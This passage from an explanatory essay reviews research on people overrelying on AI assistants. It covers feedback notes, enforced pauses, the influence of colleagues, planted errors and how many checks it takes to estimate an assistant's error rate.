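Feedback seems to have worked by interrupting the habit of asking for full answers. About 38% of people who got only feedback asked for at least one full answer, almost the same share as in the AI-only group. But after asking for one, people with feedback asked for another on the next problem 56% of the time, compared with 70% for people without it.

These notes address people's beliefs about how using AI affects their skill. They couldn't correct beliefs about how often the AI is wrong, because the researchers excluded any mention of whether anything was correct. Beliefs about the AI's accuracy may not have mattered much here, since people who trusted AI more were not clearly more likely to ask for full answers. People who doubted their own ability with fractions were much more likely to ask for them.

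The notes may not have changed any belief. They didn't make people detectably better at predicting their own test scores, and nobody asked participants how they thought AI was affecting their learning. The notes may only have reminded people of something they already knew, which could help someone like the junior researcher, who finds the AI hard to resist.

Feedback did about as well as removing the AI at protecting practice, since both groups that got feedback scored close to the group without AI. But the group with AI but no feedback wasn't clearly worse either, so there may have been little harm to prevent. The test also came right after the practice.

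### Pauses and questions

Some designs try to make people think harder before they accept an answer. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) reports experiments, first released in 2025, in which laypeople answered science questions and doctors diagnosed patients from lists of symptoms. Each person answered 30 questions, first alone and then with advice from a simulated AI. After each question, they learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

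Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. Whenever their trust was above 8, people answering the science questions had to wait ten seconds after seeing the AI's advice before giving a final answer. They then accepted wrong advice less often. In other experiments, the AI gave reasons why it might be wrong whenever trust was above 8, which reduced acceptance of wrong advice at those moments by 10–23%. Giving such reasons every time helped less.

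A ten-second pause gives people time to use what they already know but no new evidence about the AI, so it should help most when they know enough to spot the mistake. High trust triggers the pause even when that trust is warranted, so it would also slow down someone whose AI deserved a trust rating of nine.

Everyone in these experiments learned the right answer every time, which Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge rarely happens in real use. A user who never learns the right answers could experience these pauses for a year without changing their opinion of the AI. An ordinary assistant also has no measure of how much its user trusts it, and the researchers' attempts to infer this from behaviour were not accurate enough to be useful.

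There is less support for having the AI ask questions. *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) gave 108 people 20 questions about meal planning for diabetes. When the AI was wrong, participants who had first been right gave up their answer 46% of the time. The study tested six aids, each with 18 people. In one, the AI asked questions that prompted people to reflect on its suggestion. These people may have engaged more with the task, but chance would produce a difference that large about 6% of the time. Their answers didn't detectably improve.

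Another group saw a chart of how they and the AI had performed over time. This group did engage more, and their answers may have improved, but that evidence is weak too. Groups of 18 are too small to show which aid works better. Unlike the questions, though, the chart shows people how often the AI has been right.

### What colleagues see

People at work also notice whether their colleagues check. In *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, Ahana Biswas (2026) simulated 400 users who repeatedly choose between doing a task alone, accepting the AI's answer, and checking it. These users learn whether an answer is correct only if they check it. Otherwise they get a weaker and more favorable impression, much as Anna does when no customer complains.

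In the simulation, seeing colleagues accept answers unchecked makes doing the same more attractive. With a poor AI and hard tasks, users check 29% of the time without this influence and almost never when it is strong. Biswas then tried three remedies, starting from a moderate level of influence. The last column shows how much users lose by not making the best choice, on a scale where a correct answer is worth 1.

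| | How often users check | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 4% | 0.22 |
| Checking takes a quarter of the effort | 12% | 0.24 |
| Unchecked use is 40% less influential | 17% | 0.20 |
| Users also see colleagues checking | 100% | 0.07 |

The last remedy is probably less effective than it looks. Biswas assumed in the simulation that seeing a colleague check is more than three times as persuasive as seeing one not check. With a weaker assumption, checking recovers only partly. The simulation is not evidence that people actually copy each other in this way.

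A firm could also pay workers directly for checking. In the model by Huang and colleagues, rewarding checks that the employer can observe leads more workers to check the AI's output before passing it on. This could have the same effect on Anna as the regulator's rule did. But if the firm pays for the number of checks regardless of what they find, workers will earn as much for a quick glance as for a careful reading.

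### Planted errors

More checks are of little use if they miss the errors. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent. The agent's work was sometimes right, sometimes visibly broken, and sometimes had hidden defects. Participants were often very confident even when they missed the hidden defects. They ran general checks that couldn't expose the problem, or saw evidence of it and misread it.

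An employer can measure how many errors people catch by planting some. Researchers planted errors in a test of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The physicians worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. The researchers had inserted serious errors into the suggestions offered to a randomly chosen part of the group. Those physicians scored lower on diagnostic reasoning than the others, so the course didn't fully protect them from the errors.

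Planted errors can also help people learn how often the AI is wrong, though only indirectly. Suppose Ian edits product descriptions that an assistant writes. He notices mistakes in 5% of them and concludes that the other 95% are fine. Over a few weeks, his employer plants 40 errors in his drafts, corrects any he misses before publication, and then tells him that he caught ten. If he catches the assistant's own errors at the same rate, the 5% he noticed suggests a true error rate of about 20%. This corrects the assumption that kept Anna from learning, that there are no errors beyond the ones people notice.

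With only 40 planted errors, Ian's estimate is rough, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 39%. The estimate also assumes that planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. If they are easier, he will overestimate how many real errors he catches and will still overrate the assistant. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, point out that such tests measure only how well people detect the kinds of error planted. They also recommend counting false alarms, because a reviewer who rejected everything would otherwise look perfect.

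How an error is planted affects what people learn from it. *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026) describes a classroom tool that secretly made chatbots' answers wrong but plausible, so that the students designing them would encounter mistakes. It did this only when a student's instructions were unclear, vague or inconsistent, and stopped once the instructions improved. Students could reasonably conclude that good instructions prevent errors, which would make them overrate a real chatbot whenever they thought their instructions were good.

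*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes using planted errors alongside audits of past decisions and regular work without AI. If a reviewer misses the planted errors, the employer could give them a break, a different task or more training. The paper warns that this is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to do well on the measure without doing the job better. Its proposals still need testing. An audit would at least measure directly what planted errors measure only indirectly, provided the auditor picks answers at random and can recognise a wrong one.

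### How many checks it takes

Suppose a user checks an AI's answers herself and catches every error in the answers she checks. If the AI is wrong 20% of the time, she has about a 96% chance of finding at least one error in 14 checks. If it is wrong 1% of the time, she needs 299 checks for a 95% chance. The number of checks needed for a 95% chance is roughly three divided by the error rate, so an AI with a tenth of the error rate takes ten times as many checks. If she catches only a third of the errors in the answers she checks, she needs about 900 checks at the 1% error rate.

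She also can't work out the error rate from finding one error, because one error in 299 checks is consistent with a rate anywhere from about one in 12,000 to one in 54.

Anna, who pools all her experience, takes longer still. If she has seen errors in 5% of 200 unchecked answers and then finds them in 17% of the answers she checks, she needs to check about 143 before her estimated error rate passes 10% and checking seems worthwhile. After 2,000 unchecked answers, she would need to check about 1,430.

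The table shows what happens to Anna if the assistant is better, with everything else the same.

| True error rate | Errors she sees without checking | Errors she sees with checking | Checked answers she needs after 200 unchecked ones | What she loses on each answer she doesn't check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 17% | 143 | £8.00 |
| 15% | 3.75% | 12.75% | 455 | £4.00 |
| 12% | 3% | 10.2% | 7,000 | £1.60 |

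She could avoid most of this by keeping a separate count of the answers she has checked. At a 20% error rate, she would expect to find about three errors in her first 20 checks, which would be surprising if the assistant were right 95% of the time.

As models improve, people need more checks to find out that they overrate one. But the mistake also costs them less, and for Anna it soon costs nothing. At a 20% error rate, 14 checks cost her £112 and save her £224 on average. At 1%, 299 checks would cost £2,392, save £239 on average, and only confirm that she was right not to check.

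The difficulty is greater for people who use a very reliable AI for work where a single mistake is expensive. If a wrong answer cost Anna £5,000 instead of £100, a check would be worth £40 to her even at a 1% error rate, and she should check every answer. But if she checked 100 answers, she would have a 45% chance of finding no errors, and she might well stop checking.

Having a second AI do the checking would save people effort. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI reviewer on drafts with planted errors in figures from company accounts. The reviewer caught a third of the errors when it could look up one line of the accounts, and all of them with nine look-ups. Errors that don't contradict a line in a table would presumably be harder to catch.

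A good automated checker can also leave staff less able to find errors themselves. In Gan and Gan's model, a firm decides how much to spend on maintaining that ability, and it spends less when its automated checker is better. With the best of three checkers, the firm finds 99.3% of errors while the checker works but only 21.5% when it first breaks down. With the worst, it finds 86.8% while the checker works and 75.0% when it first breaks down. Spending less on staff is reasonable for the firm because the better checker lowers its overall costs, but it would be a poor choice for a hospital that has to work safely during every breakdown.

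### Borrowing other people's checks

Anna could share the checking with others who use the same assistant. If 1,000 brokers split the cost of checking 300 randomly chosen answers, each would pay £2.40 at her rate of £8 a check. A published or pooled record could therefore replace personal experience just when that experience becomes too expensive to gather.

The record has to come from answers that somebody has checked. If 1,000 people like Anna pooled their customers' complaints, they would get a very precise estimate of a 5% error rate for an assistant that is wrong 20% of the time. In Biswas's simulation, letting users learn from each other's experiences made their opinions more alike but hardly changed how much wrong output they accepted.

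People pay some attention to an AI's record. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes earlier research in which a model's stated and observed accuracy both affected trust more than the confidence score attached to each answer did. A general warning seems to have much less effect. *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) reports a trial in which 186 medical students changed their diagnosis in about 16% of the cases where the AI disagreed with them, whether or not they saw the warning.

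However, people don't respond to a record as strongly as they could. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) had 577 people watch an AI tool attempt ten diagrams, of which it got one, three or five wrong, and then see a summary of the results. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn 50 cents if it drew the right diagram. Someone who took the record at face value and didn't mind risk would have bid 45, 35 or 25 cents, but the average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents. Participants had to write the tool's instructions, so some may have bid low because they doubted themselves rather than the tool.

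*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports another experiment, in which people learned that an AI had been right about 76% of the time. They saw its answer to each question but got only 49.8% right. If the AI was as accurate on these questions, they would have done far better by copying it. So showing people an AI's record doesn't ensure good decisions, even when the record should lead them to trust the AI more.

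A change in trust does not always change behaviour. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested a tool that matches each claim in an AI's answer about research papers with the evidence for it. Participants trusted the AI less when they used this tool than with a simpler one, but they relied on the AI's answers about as much with both.

Even people who make full use of a record will misjudge an assistant's reliability if the record doesn't match their work. Suppose 95% of an assistant's questions are about simple facts, which it gets wrong 1% of the time, and 5% are about tax law, where it is wrong 20% of the time. The pooled record shows an error rate of about 2%, so a tax adviser who relies on it will expect a tenth of the errors she gets. GPT-5-mini's results in the tests by Xu and colleagues varied even more between kinds of question.

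An AI's reliability also depends on how people use it. Researchers at the University of Oxford found a gap between how well language models scored on standard tests and how well they worked with real users, who struggled to tell good information from bad in the answers. Adam Mahdi, the study's senior author, said that standard tests alone can't show whether such systems are safe. A record of an AI's performance can also go out of date when a company replaces the model.

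Breaking the record down by kind of question should help the tax adviser, but people don't always draw the right lessons from such detail. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) reports that people who were taught about a language model's patterns of failure became better at predicting its failures in ten subjects and worse in four.

The adviser could also combine the record with a few checks of her own. She would only need to find out whether her own error rate is far from 2%, not measure it precisely. Twenty perfect checks would turn up two or more errors about 6% of the time if the rate were 2%, and about 93% of the time if it were 20%. She would have to repeat the checks whenever the model changed, and they would work only if she knew enough tax law to recognise a wrong answer.
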